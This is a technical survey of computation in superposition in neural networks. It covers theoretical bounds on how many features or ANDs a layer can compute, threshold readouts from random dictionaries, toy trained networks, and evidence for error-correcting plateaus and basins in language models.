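*Rotations in Superposition*, a follow-up post, tested the corrected method by setting the weights of a network by hand. Each circuit was to rotate a two-dimensional vector by a fixed angle in each of six layers. A plain rotation turns a small error into another small error of the same size, so it lacks the robustness that the method requires. The experiment therefore gave each circuit an indicator α, which is 1 if the circuit is active and 0 if it is not, and which sets the output to zero when the circuit is off. Two ReLUs keep the indicator clean by computing

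ReLU(2α − 0.5) − ReLU(2α − 1.5).

Adler and Shavit use this same threshold, which stays at 0 up to α = 1/4 and at 1 from α = 3/4. A single ReLU, such as ReLU(2α − 1), would double any error in an active circuit's indicator at every layer.

With 1,000 neurons per layer and four neurons per circuit, it was difficult to fit about 500 circuits without the errors growing out of control. The main failure occurred when noise switched on the indicator of an inactive circuit, which then added more noise to the others. The formula gives 62,500 circuits for k = 1, but it describes very wide networks and leaves out constant factors. One of the researchers says in the comments that the method works well when T(w/d)² is below 0.004. At this size, that means fewer than 250 circuits, and 250 would fit if each circuit had four neurons to itself.

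The post tentatively suggests that language models could still remember so many facts by reusing circuits. "Where is the Eiffel Tower?" and "What is the capital of France?" have the same answer, so the two lookups could share the neurons that produce "Paris". A model that did this would need far fewer independent circuits than one would expect from the number of facts.

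## Limits on computing in superposition

The number of features that d activations can store grows exponentially with d, but the constructions in the previous section compute at most about d² new features per layer. Adler and Shavit showed that no layer can do much better if its weights have to determine which functions it computes. They proved this by counting how many different functions the weights can specify.

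### Counting functions

When a network's architecture is fixed, each setting of its weights computes one function. Weights with B bits in total have 2^B possible settings, so the architecture can compute at most 2^B functions. It therefore needs at least log₂ N bits of weights to be able to compute any of N functions. For example, three features can be rearranged in six ways. Two bits have only four settings, so a network that can be set to perform any of these rearrangements needs at least three bits.

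This argument applies to any activation function and any pattern of connections, whether or not the inputs and outputs are in superposition, because it does not depend on how the network turns its weights into a function.

For ANDs, Adler and Shavit fix m′ pairs of features and consider every order in which the m′ results could appear in the output. Each of the m′! orders is a different function. Since log₂(m′!) is about m′ log₂ m′ − 1.44m′, the weights need on the order of m′ log m′ bits. If each weight has a fixed number of bits, the number of weights is of the same order. A layer with d inputs and d outputs has d² weights, so d must be at least of order √(m′ log m′). Equivalently, d neurons can compute at most on the order of d²/log d features.

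The simplest example is a layer that only rearranges its features. One million features have 1,000,000! possible orders, so the layer needs at least log₂(1,000,000!), or about 18.5 million, bits to specify one. That is about 2.3 million weights of 8 bits each, the number in a square layer with about 1,520 neurons.

Such a layer could still have more than 650 features per neuron. But if few features are active, storing them takes only on the order of log m neurons, far fewer than moving them to chosen directions. The construction for rearranging features needs on the order of √m log m neurons, or about 20,000 here if the constant factor is 1, so the true minimum may be well above 1,520 neurons.

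Wider layers have more capacity per neuron because the number of weights grows with the square of the width. With 8-bit weights, doubling the width from 2,048 to 4,096 neurons raises the limit from about 1.7 million to 6.3 million rearranged features.

### What the bound assumes

The number of bits per weight matters because a single weight with unlimited precision could encode a whole list of functions. The example needs about 2,150 neurons with 4-bit weights and about 1,075 with 16-bit weights. Adler and Shavit show that their construction needs only a constant number of bits per weight on average, so it does not depend on high precision.

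Converting the number of weights to a number of neurons assumes a fixed number of square layers. If the 2.3 million weights were divided among ten layers, each layer would need only about 480 neurons, though the ten together would have 4,800. A network can also have many weights and few hidden neurons if its output layer is very wide.

The bound applies to the family of functions as a whole and sets no minimum for any particular one. For example, moving every feature by one place takes very few bits to describe. Such exceptions are rare, since fewer than one rearrangement in 1,000 can have a description more than ten bits shorter than the full 18.5 million.

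A trained language model computes only one function, so the bound does not directly limit how many features it computes. Adler and Shavit suggest applying the argument to everything the architecture could learn. They imagine training the architecture on differently shuffled versions of a text with r words. If sufficiently different shufflings always produced functions that disagreed on enough inputs, the weights would need on the order of r log r bits. They do not attempt a proof, and the premise is uncertain because two shuffled texts have the same word frequencies and almost no other regularities. A network that does not memorize the texts might therefore learn nearly the same function from both.

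The difference between a family of functions and a single function also matters for compression. Adler and Shavit present their result as a limit on methods that remove weights or store them with fewer bits. A compressed network can no longer represent some functions, but it may still represent the one its users need.

Finally, the outputs must appear in a specified order, in a code that does not change with the function. Without this condition, rearranging features would require no computation, because one could relabel the directions and leave the activations unchanged. In a trained network, the next layer learns at the same time, so it may be able to adapt to whatever arrangement is convenient.

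If only the set of m′ pairs matters and not their order, the number of functions is the number of ways to choose m′ pairs from all m(m − 1)/2. The weights then need at least

m′ log₂(m(m − 1)/(2m′))

bits. Choosing 100,000 of the 499,500 pairs of 1,000 features takes about 361,000 bits, and putting the results in a specified order takes another 1.5 million. Most of the bound in this example therefore comes from the order, and Adler and Shavit acknowledge that their main result may overstate the limits when the order does not matter.

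### Allowing for errors

Adler and Shavit also consider networks that are always wrong on some fraction ε of the inputs. Two functions that differ on only a few inputs can then share one setting of the weights, so the proof counts only functions that are far apart:

1. Select a set of functions in which any two differ on more than a fraction 2ε of the inputs.
2. Choose the weights for one of these functions, F. The network disagrees with F on at most a fraction ε of the inputs.
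3. Every other function in the set differs from F on more than 2ε, so it disagrees with the network on more than ε.
4. F is therefore the closest function in the set to what the network computes, so the weights still identify F.

Error-correcting codes work the same way. If this set has N members, the weights need at least log₂ N bits. For rearrangements of m features, with one test input per feature, Adler and Shavit find such a set with at least ((1 − 2ε)m)! members. The table shows the result for one million features.

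| Share of test inputs that may fail | Bits needed | Neurons with 8-bit weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.5 million | 1,520 |
| 1% | 18.1 million | 1,500 |
| 10% | 14.5 million | 1,350 |
| 25% | 8.7 million | 1,050 |

Tolerating errors thus saves little unless the network may fail on a large share of its features.

With ANDs, the choice of test inputs matters more. If a layer must compute 100,000 of the 50 million ANDs of 10,000 features, a network that always outputs zero is right on 99.8% of the inputs with two active features. Adler and Shavit therefore use m′ test inputs, each of which makes one of the required ANDs true. The error rate is then the share of required ANDs that fail. With these inputs, the network still needs on the order of m′ log m′ bits for any fixed ε below 1/2.

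If the order of the outputs does not matter, the proven minimum when errors are allowed falls to order m′ bits. This weaker result requires ε below 1/8 and covers only lists that contain at most half of all possible pairs.

### Why the universal AND does not break the bound

The universal AND, which computes the AND of every pair of features, seems to contradict this limit. In one earlier example, a layer of 10,000 neurons made almost 200 million ANDs of 20,000 superposed features readable. Specifying an arbitrary order for that many ANDs takes about 5.2 billion bits, but the layer has only 100 million weights, or 800 million bits at 8 bits per weight. Hänni and colleagues prove that if the number of active features stays fixed, the total number of features can grow as any fixed power of d, so the number of readable ANDs can far exceed d².

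The results are compatible because the universal AND is one fixed function that includes every pair, so the weights do not have to specify which pairs to compute. There is only one way to choose all the pairs, and log₂ 1 = 0, so the bound for unordered outputs requires no bits. This fits the finding that random weights can make every AND readable, although they contain no information about the task.

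The information about order is in the probes. To read the AND of two particular features, someone outside the layer must select the probe for that pair. Each probe in the example averages about 25 neurons, so the 200 million probes have 5 billion nonzero coefficients, 50 times the number of weights in the layer.

If the probes were part of the network, they would form an output layer with 200 million neurons. The minimum number of bits would still apply, but the output layer would not be square, so the number of hidden neurons could be small. An earlier construction by Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni gives every output its own coordinate, and Adler and Shavit note that it uses fewer neurons than their bound for square layers.

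The limit on neurons also applies when the next layer has the same width and must use a chosen list of results. The d × d matrix between the layers must combine the probes and send each result to a particular direction, so its weights must specify the list. The deep networks of Hänni and colleagues pass on only about m chosen ANDs per layer. This requires a width of at least order √(m log m), and theirs is of order m^(2/3), so they are within the limit.

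| Task for d neurons, with few features active | How the number of features can grow |
|---|---|
| Store features | exponentially with d |
| Make every AND readable with outside probes | as any fixed power of d |
| Compute any specified list of ANDs for a next layer of width d | at most as d²/log d |

### Approximate values and exact thresholds

Even for chosen lists of ANDs, the two main constructions handle different numbers of features, about d^1.5 in Hänni and colleagues' deep networks and close to d² in Adler and Shavit's. Borobia and colleagues attribute this difference to how accurate each method's readings must be. Hänni and colleagues' method keeps every feature's reading close to its true value, while Adler and Shavit's needs only enough accuracy for a threshold to give the right answer after each stage.

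The same activations can meet one of the two requirements and fail the other. Suppose that one million features have random unit directions in 1,000 dimensions and that ten are active. The limit on average interference implies that every linear readout with a gain of 1 has a root-mean-square error of at least about 0.1. But applying a threshold of about 0.62 to the projection onto each feature's direction produces only about one mistake per 1,000 inputs across all one million features.

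Borobia and colleagues prove a general version for d² random directions. If k is below a constant times d/log d, thresholding at 1/2 identifies all active features with probability approaching 1. On the same inputs, every linear readout with a gain of 1 has an error of at least order √(k/d).

An error of 0.1 in a single reading does little harm, but each neuron in the next layer adds up many readings. If r random neurons with random signs represent each feature, a neuron adds up about mr/d readings, and the sum of their errors has a standard deviation of about

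√(mrk)/d.

Hänni and colleagues need r to be about √(d/k) to keep readings accurate, so for fixed k, m must stay well below d^1.5. With thresholds, r can be about log m, so m can grow almost as fast as d².

For instance, with one million neurons and two active features, keeping the sum's standard deviation at 0.1 allows about 7 million features when r is 707 and about 185 million when r is 27.

Both methods round neuron values, so the larger capacity comes from the shorter codes that thresholds allow. Adler and Shavit's codes have no random signs, so errors add up instead of partly cancelling, which loses another factor of about log m. Their construction reaches order d²/log² d features, compared with an upper limit of order d²/log d. Borobia and colleagues do not resolve the remaining logarithmic factor.

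The d^1.5 scale comes from Hänni and colleagues' method, and their theorem does not rule out a better method that also keeps readings accurate. The comparison assumes that very few features are active, because Adler and Shavit's width grows exponentially with the number of active features.

### Reading every AND from one stored vector

Li and colleagues study how large the stored vector must be if a separate threshold unit reads the AND of each pair. The unit for features i and j adds their two readings and outputs 1 if

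⟨a_i + a_j, x⟩ > θ.

The feature directions have independent, normally distributed coordinates, and a random set of k features is active. Without interference, the sum is 0, 1 or 2, so the obvious bias is θ = 3/2.

If every output has to be correct, the most extreme readings determine the necessary dimension d. The noise in a reading has standard deviation σ = √(k/d). The largest error, in standard deviations, is usually about λ₁ = √(2 ln k) among the k active features and λ₀ = √(2 ln(m − k)) among the m − k inactive ones.

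The likeliest false positive combines the highest active reading, about 1 + σλ₁, with the highest inactive reading, about σλ₀. The likeliest missed AND combines the two lowest active readings, each about 1 − σλ₁. The bias must lie between the two sums:

1 + σ(λ₁ + λ₀) < θ < 2 − 2σλ₁.

Such a bias exists if σ(3λ₁ + λ₀) is below 1, which means d must exceed k(3λ₁ + λ₀)². If θ stays at 3/2, false positives are the stricter constraint, and d must exceed 4k(λ₁ + λ₀)².

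Li and colleagues also consider a different criterion, under which the expected number of wrong outputs has to approach zero. This number adds up the failure probabilities of all pairs. About k(m − k) pairs have one active feature, and the sum of their two readings has noise of √2σ. With a bias of 3/2, they cause few errors on average once

1/2 > √2σ · √(2 ln(k(m − k))),

or d > 8k(λ₁² + λ₀²). The table gives all four thresholds. The fourth column shows what they become when ln k is negligible compared with ln m.

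| Bias | Criterion | Dimensions needed | Very sparse limit | m = 100,000, k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/2 | few expected errors | 8k(λ₁² + λ₀²) | 16k ln m | 4,640 |
| 3/2 | all outputs correct | 4k(λ₁ + λ₀)² | 8k ln m | 4,200 |
| Optimized | few expected errors | 2k(√2λ₁ + √(λ₁² + λ₀²))² | 4k ln m | 3,130 |
| Optimized | all outputs correct | k(3λ₁ + λ₀)² | 2k ln m | 2,950 |

The constants 16, 8, 4 and 2 approximate the thresholds poorly at moderate sizes. In the example, ln k is about a quarter of ln m, and 2k ln m would give 461 dimensions instead of 2,950. The highest threshold is 1.6 times the lowest, although the constants differ by a factor of eight. When ln k is nearly as large as ln m, all four thresholds are about 32k ln k.

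Optimizing the bias helps because many more pairs can produce a false positive than a missed AND. In the example, about 2 million pairs have one active feature and only 190 have two, so the best bias at 2,950 dimensions is about 1.6 instead of 1.5.

### Why shared readings matter

The two error criteria differ because the pairs share readings. The 2 million pairs with one active feature use only 20 active readings and 99,980 inactive ones. At 4,640 dimensions with a bias of 3/2, a given pair most often fails when both its readings are about 3.8 standard deviations too high. Because there are only 20 active readings, an active reading is that high on only about one input in 700. On such an input, about seven inactive readings are high enough to cause an error with it, so several ANDs fail together. These rare inputs raise the expected number of errors but barely affect how often every output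 is correct.

Li and colleagues describe the difference geometrically, with each pair as a point whose coordinates are the errors in its two readings, measured in standard deviations. If N pairs had independent readings, the points would roughly fill a disc of radius √(2 ln N). Because the pairs share readings, their points instead form a grid in a rectangle that extends λ₁ in one direction and λ₀ in the other. An AND fails if its point lies beyond a diagonal line, and the disc reaches further towards this line than the rectangle does. For gates with more inputs, the disc becomes a ball and the rectangle becomes a box.

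If no two ANDs share a feature, no readings are shared and this difference disappears. Li and colleagues also analyse an intermediate case, in which each active feature has its own set of D inactive partners. In that case, sharing lowers the requirement only when D is larger than k. A layer that computes a short list of ANDs may therefore benefit less from shared readings than the table indicates.

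Simulations matched the formulas. Li and colleagues used the exact distribution of the readings, which let them test very large dictionaries without constructing the directions. One test had 1,024 active features out of about a trillion, and 35% more dimensions than the lowest threshold. The optimized bias got every AND right in 3,984 of 4,096 random draws, while a bias of 3/2 did so in 2. At the threshold, the success rate was about 15%, close to the prediction, so reliable reading takes noticeably more dimensions than the table gives.

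A more extreme test used 1,024^64 features, far more than any network could have, and a bias of 3/2. With 50% more dimensions than the threshold for getting all outputs right, none of the 4,096 draws had an error. But the calculated expected number of errors was about 2.8 × 10¹⁹, because of inputs too rare to appear in the simulation.

### What these thresholds count

Li and colleagues count the dimensions of the stored vector, not the neurons that read it. In the example with 100,000 features, reading every AND takes about 5 billion threshold units, each with 2,950 input weights. So the result does not mean that 2,950 neurons can compute 5 billion ANDs, and it does not conflict with Adler and Shavit's bound.

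Storing the results for another layer would take more dimensions than reading them. Twenty active features produce 190 active ANDs, one for each pair. If each of the 5 billion ANDs had its own random direction, the earlier condition for detecting features with a threshold would require about 18,700 dimensions.

The thresholds also assume that the active features are unrelated to the directions. Li and colleagues prove that, for very sparse features and a bias of 3/2, the requirement rises to order k² log m if the units must be correct for every set of k active features.

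A different code could use far fewer dimensions in principle. Number the features from 1 to m, and store the coefficients of the polynomial

p(y) = the product of (y − l)² over all active features l.

Then p(i) is 0 if feature i is active and at least 1 if it is not, so p(i) + p(j) is 0 if both features are active and at least 1 otherwise. This sum is linear in the coefficients, so a threshold unit can compute it. The code needs only 2k numbers, or 40 in the example. But with 20 active features out of 100,000, a coefficient can be as large as about 10²⁰⁰, and even a tiny relative error in it would be much larger than the difference of 1 that the unit has to detect. Li and colleagues conclude that the k log m scale describes what threshold units can read from a random linear dictionary, not the minimum for every possible code.

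### Reading gates compared with recovering features

A network could also detect each feature with its own threshold and then compute the ANDs from exact values. Li and colleagues compare this with reading the ANDs directly, using the same random directions and requiring every output to be correct. Detecting the features takes k(λ₁ + λ₀)² dimensions, and computing the ANDs then adds no further error. In the example, this comes to 1,050 dimensions, compared with 2,950 for reading the ANDs directly. When m = k⁴, detecting the features takes 18k ln k dimensions and reading the ANDs directly takes 50k ln k.

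Direct reading needs more dimensions because it adds noisy readings before applying a threshold. Its bias has to separate the sum of the two lowest active readings from the sum of the highest active and highest inactive readings. A threshold for single features only has to separate the lowest active reading from the highest inactive one. Direct reading needs about four times as many dimensions when ln k is close to ln m, but the difference disappears when features are so sparse that ln k is negligible.

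The difference is larger for some other gates. The table uses the same 100,000 features with 20 active. Detecting the features first would take 1,050 dimensions in every row.

| Gate | Dimensions for direct reading | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AND of two features | k(3λ₁ + λ₀)² | 2,950 |
| OR of two features | k(λ₁ + 3λ₀)² | 5,670 |
| AND of three features | k(5λ₁ + λ₀)² | 5,810 |
| Majority of three features | k(3λ₁ + 3λ₀)² | 9,450 |

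An OR is harder to read than an AND because a false positive can come from two inactive features, and there are almost 5 billion such pairs. The OR's bias must separate the sum of the two highest inactive readings from the sum of the lowest active reading and the lowest inactive one.

Detecting the features before computing with them requires an intermediate layer of 100,000 threshold units, one per feature, so the features are no longer in superposition in that layer. A narrow layer has too few units for this and has to apply its thresholds to neurons that many features share.

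Li and colleagues' lower limits on the number of dimensions needed to get every output right also assume that all units combine their two readings with the same weights and bias. It is an open question whether units with individually adapted probes could work with fewer dimensions. Li and colleagues also leave open how reliable the outputs would be with correlated or learned directions, which a trained network is likely to have.

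## What small trained networks do

The theory of superposed computation uses layers whose weights are designed or drawn at random. Training by gradient descent could find the same schemes, different ones or none. Researchers have looked for these schemes in small networks with known features, and have searched language models for the error correction that the theory requires. Most of the small networks have only one hidden layer, so they cannot decode iteratively. Researchers can use them to test whether training finds a one-step scheme, but not whether it would still do so if an iterative scheme were possible.

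### A learned universal AND

Newgas (2025) trained a network on the universal AND in *Computational Superposition in a Toy Model of the U-AND Problem*. Each input had exactly k active binary features, and each feature had its own coordinate. After one layer of ReLU neurons, a linear readout had to output the AND of every pair of features. Since most pairs have no active member, Newgas weighted the errors so that pairs with zero, one and two active features counted equally as groups.

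When k was small, the network learned the task. Each neuron's input weights took only two values, in roughly equal numbers and no apparent pattern, and every neuron responded to every feature. The sparse construction of Hänni and colleagues also uses two values, but they are 1 and 0, and most of the weights are 0.

Grouping the neurons by the signs of their weights from features 1 and 2 shows how such a layer computes an AND. The table lists each group's output in Newgas's simplified example, which leaves out interference from other features.

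| Active features | Both weights positive | Only weight 1 positive | Only weight 2 positive | Both weights negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the first and last groups, subtracting the middle two and multiplying by 4 gives 0, 0, 0 and 1, which is the AND. The probe for Hänni and colleagues' random layer uses the same rule.

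Newgas argues that dense weights can reduce noise. If the share of connected inputs rises from 5% to 50%, the variance of each neuron's interference is about five times as large, but 100 times as many neurons receive both features of a given pair, so the average over those neurons is less noisy. The advantage shrinks as k grows, because the four groups then respond more alike and the readout needs larger weights to tell them apart. In one setting, training began to produce poorer solutions at about ten active features, and some of these solutions left the first layer almost unchanged.

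Training the first layer may not matter much even when k is small. When Newgas froze that layer at random weights and trained only the readout, the loss was worse by just a constant factor. This result supports the random-layer theory better than the sparse construction.

Other combinations of the four groups give any function of the two features, including XOR. Newgas credits Sam Marks with the concern that a probe for feature 1 could learn this XOR instead if feature 2 never appears in its training data, because the XOR equals feature 1 whenever feature 2 is absent. In the example above, reading the XOR takes weights about 2.4 times as large as reading feature 1, so Newgas predicts that a penalty on large weights would usually lead the probe to learn feature 1, though in some settings the penalty favors the XOR.

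The inputs in this experiment were not in superposition, so the network had nothing to decode before computing. To compare one-step with iterative decoding, one would give superposed inputs to a deeper network and check whether later layers subtract interference from earlier estimates. Newgas leaves superposed and noisy inputs to future work.

### Fifty neurons and one hundred functions

*Interpretability in parameter space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced a task in which a single layer of 50 ReLU neurons had to compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse features. If each neuron handled one feature, the layer could compute 50 of these functions and ignore the rest. The trained network had a lower loss than this solution would give, which seemed to show computation in superposition.

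Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2025), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found another explanation. The network embedded the features as random directions in 1,000 dimensions and read the outputs along the same directions. It also had a residual connection, which carried the input past the neurons. Two such directions typically overlap by about 0.03, so every feature that arrived by this route contained a little of the other 99. In effect, the neurons had to produce

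ReLU(z) + Mz,

where the mixing matrix M describes the cross-talk that they should cancel. The second term is linear, so a network can reduce this part of the loss without computing any more ReLUs.

The network's advantage grew with the size of the mixing matrix M and vanished when Bhagat and colleagues removed M. The neurons' weights also lay mostly in the directions of M's top 50 eigenvectors. A solution they derived from M alone had a similar pattern of losses but did not match the trained network. M therefore accounts for the advantage, but the network's exact solution remains partly unexplained.

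Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the residual connection and changed the loss. Each feature was active 2% of the time, with a value between −1 and 1. The network computed half of the features perfectly and ignored the others when trained on the usual squared error, but computed all 100 about equally well when trained on the fourth power of the error. Computing only half of the features would have made the fourth-power loss 28 times as high.

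Raising errors to a higher power in the loss penalizes concentrating them on a few features more heavily. Suppose a neuron can either compute one feature exactly and miss another by 1, or miss both by the same amount. The second option has a lower total squared error only if that amount is below 0.71, but it has a lower total fourth-power error if the amount is below 0.84. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that errors were spread evenly at every exponent they tried between 2.5 and 8.

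Networks trained with squared error can still use superposition. The reconstruction models of Elhage and colleagues were trained this way and stored more features than dimensions, but they had a ReLU on every output to remove interference. In the compressed-computation network, the ReLUs come before a purely linear readout, so nothing removes interference from the outputs.

The network trained on the fourth power gives each feature a codeword, a set of five to seven neurons with input weights of about 0.34. All other input weights are about −0.02. Each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords, but two codewords share about half a neuron on average. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved one feature's activations onto the neurons of another feature's codeword, the second feature had the largest output in every case.

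The readout is almost a scaled copy of the input weights' pseudoinverse, the matrix that comes closest to undoing those weights. The network also shrinks its outputs to about 81% of their correct values, which, like a negative bias, reduces false outputs on inactive features.

This description explains most of the network's performance. Keeping the codewords but reducing everything else to three numbers (the two weight values and the readout scale) raised the loss by only 13%. New five-neuron codewords, chosen to balance the load and reduce overlaps, did equally well. Random codewords gave 1.9 times the trained network's loss, so keeping overlaps small matters more than which neurons each codeword uses.

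Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim see the result as a likely instance of the sparse codes that Hänni and colleagues proposed, although the task is different. The evidence that the neurons are shared is strong, because no residual connection can account for the gain. It is less clear how far the result generalizes. In a larger network with 1,000 features and 500 neurons, they checked only that the errors were evenly spread. Language models also usually train on cross-entropy, which penalizes giving the correct next word a low probability, so their behavior can't be inferred directly from results with either version of the loss.

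This network has one hidden layer and a linear readout, so it can only work in one step. A deeper version could show whether training produces layers that correct errors, a question that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim leave open.

### How the loss affects readability

Borobia and colleagues trained 400 small networks to test the effect of the loss more widely. For each network, they calculated how many features can be active before a linear readout with a threshold must get some feature wrong on some input, even if each feature has its own probe and threshold. The table gives the results for networks with twice as many features as neurons. A limit of 4.49 means detection is possible with up to four active features.

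| Neurons | Fourth-power loss | Squared error | Untrained random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4.49 | 1.00 | 3.16 |
| 100 | 6.02 | 1.00 | 4.43 |
| 200 | 8.04 | 1.01 | 6.24 |
| 400 | 10.51 | 1.07 | 8.91 |

Networks trained on squared error also had average interference 18.6 to 32.3 times the minimum at unit gain. For networks trained on the fourth power of the error, this ratio never exceeded 1.0006. Random directions had ratios between 1.0025 and 1.0187, so a ratio near 1 is again not evidence of learning.

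Some features may still be readable despite the failure under squared error. Borobia and colleagues trace the failure to large differences in the lengths of the feature directions. A feature with a very short direction is easy to confuse with a combination of others. Such differences would be expected if these networks also ignored about half of their features. The lengths also affect the interference ratio, so 18.6 is not comparable with the ratios of the released dictionaries, whose directions Borobia and colleagues had scaled to equal length.

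The improvement over random directions comes from training the directions, not the readout. With 100 neurons, training only the readout gave a limit of 4.12, while training both gave 6.01. The advantage may not last in wider networks, since the trained limit was 42% above the random one with 50 neurons but only 18% above it with 400. However, every network had the same number of training steps, so the widest ones may have needed more.

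Borobia and colleagues also compared each network's own readout with linear probes fitted to its hidden activations. A decoder succeeded only if it identified all active features at once. With the fourth power and 400 neurons, the network's readout worked with two more active features than the probes did. On untrained directions, the probes did better by 1 to 2.6 features. Linear probes can represent the network's readout exactly, so where the readout did better, the fitting procedure missed a better solution. A poor result from a fitted probe therefore does not prove that a network lacks a good one-step readout.

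None of these comparisons includes an iterative decoder. One could run L1 decoding or matching pursuit on the same activations and measure how many more active features it handles. This would show how much information the one-step readout leaves unused, but not that the network decodes iteratively. The weights of all 400 networks are public, so the comparison would need no new training.

### Channels and codewords

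Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) study small networks through feature channel coding, which Borobia and colleagues describe as a combinatorial view of superposition. Like Adler and Shavit's construction, this approach focuses on which neurons serve each feature. The codewords in the compressed-computation network fit this view, but they cannot distinguish input channels from output channels because each output depends on one input feature and the same neurons therefore identify both.

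A list of ANDs would separate the two, since several features could then share one output channel. Newgas's network computes ANDs but has no small channels, because every neuron helps to read every pair. This may reflect its task, the universal AND, which requires all pairs. Small channels are useful when a layer has to compute a chosen list of ANDs.

Finding channels in the weights shows that features share neurons, but not whether a deeper network removes the resulting interference by thresholding or by subtracting earlier estimates. Determining this would again require disabling the suspected correction.

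### Plateaus in language models

In language models the true features are unknown, so the evidence is less direct. Besides the plateaus in GPT-2 Small, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, tested the theory's second prediction, that a change along a feature's direction should have more effect than other changes because error correction must preserve features while removing noise.

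The plateaus have held up better than the first tests of direction. Lee (2024) found that the baselines for the second prediction were flawed because the comparison directions involved subtracting the original activation, so they did not isolate the effect of a new direction. With an improved baseline, *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) found that directions from sparse autoencoders could have either a larger or a smaller effect, depending on the type of autoencoder and how many features it activated.

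*Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) found similar stable regions in other models. The regions were absent from models with random weights, and their boundaries sharpened with training and model size. Different regions seemed to correspond to different meanings. Moving between two prompts usually crossed only one boundary, even though hundreds or thousands of neurons switched on or off along the way.

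Training therefore produces plateaus, but not necessarily because of superposition. A model that handles ordinary text correctly must give similar outputs for many slightly different activations, and it could do this even if every feature had its own dimension.

Artificial activations provide a harder test of whether a model corrects errors feature by feature. If it does, a suitable sum of feature directions should have a plateau around it. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova et al., 2024) built such sums from autoencoder directions and found no plateaus like those around real activations. Either the autoencoder's directions were wrong, they were combined in the wrong way, or the plateaus depend on more than the individual features.

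### Are feature directions special?

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, designed a test that needs only candidate features. They rotated an activation at an early layer towards one direction, towards another, or towards a mixture of the two. They then measured how far it had to turn before the activations near the end of the model changed by a set amount. For mixtures, they fitted the equation

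u^p + v^p = 1.

u and v are the parts of the change along the two directions, each divided by the change needed along that direction alone. If p is 2, a mixture is as effective as a pure direction after this rescaling. If p is larger, a mixture has to be stronger to have the same effect, so the model is more sensitive to the pure directions.

When the value is 2, the response depends on a quadratic function of the change. Such a function has at most d independent directions of sensitivity, so it cannot favour many more than d features over their mixtures. The table gives results for the language model Gemma-2-9B.

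| Directions | Mean p | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Average differences between matched prompts | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 |
| Most active autoencoder directions | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 |
| Directions optimized for a large later effect | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 |
| Average differences between random prompts | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 |
| Random directions | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 |

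The matched prompts differed in one property, such as gender. The result for these directions also held in five other models. The random-prompt control makes the result more convincing because its directions also come from real activations but have no shared meaning. But the effect is small. At the median value of 2.3 for matched prompts, an equal mixture has to be only about 5% stronger than a pure direction.

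Candidate directions that don't exactly match the true features could partly explain this. In a small denoising network with known features, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found values of 3 to 3.4, which fell to between 2.3 and 2.6 when the test directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the true features. But their preliminary searches for directions with high values also found some directions that did not otherwise behave like features, so they regard a value above 2 as necessary but not sufficient for a feature.

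The plateaus could reflect feature-specific error correction, but they could also reflect a general robustness that the model learned. Or real activations could lie on a curved surface, with later layers moving activations that deviate slightly back onto it. Neither of these last two explanations requires the model to recover a list of features. The main measurement also spans nearly the whole model, so it combines the effects of many layers and cannot distinguish thresholds within a layer from repeated corrections.

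In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) moved activations along circles and measured where a block of layers pushed nearby points apart or drew them together. Two real activations usually lay in separate basins, which are regions where points spread apart less, with a barrier of greater expansion between them. Synthetic activations with matching statistics generally shared one basin. Barrier height distinguished real from synthetic activations well in all three models tested.

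Synthetic activations also became more like real ones over successive layers. At first their lengths grew too quickly or shrank, but their growth rate gradually approached that of real activations. Finlayson and colleagues interpret this as error correction spread over many layers.

The basins are also useful for steering a model's output. When Finlayson and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B from English to Chinese, they adjusted the steering strength so that each activation landed in the Chinese basin. On text from a new source, 6.6% of the output was not in Chinese, compared with 8.2% using the best fixed strength. This is evidence that the basins affect behaviour, but not that they exist to correct interference between superposed features.

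Gradual correction is closer to iterative decoding than anything in the single-layer networks, but a series of one-step filters could also produce it. Neither 2026 language-model study tested whether disabling the neurons that seem to make the correction brings back interference between overlapping features.
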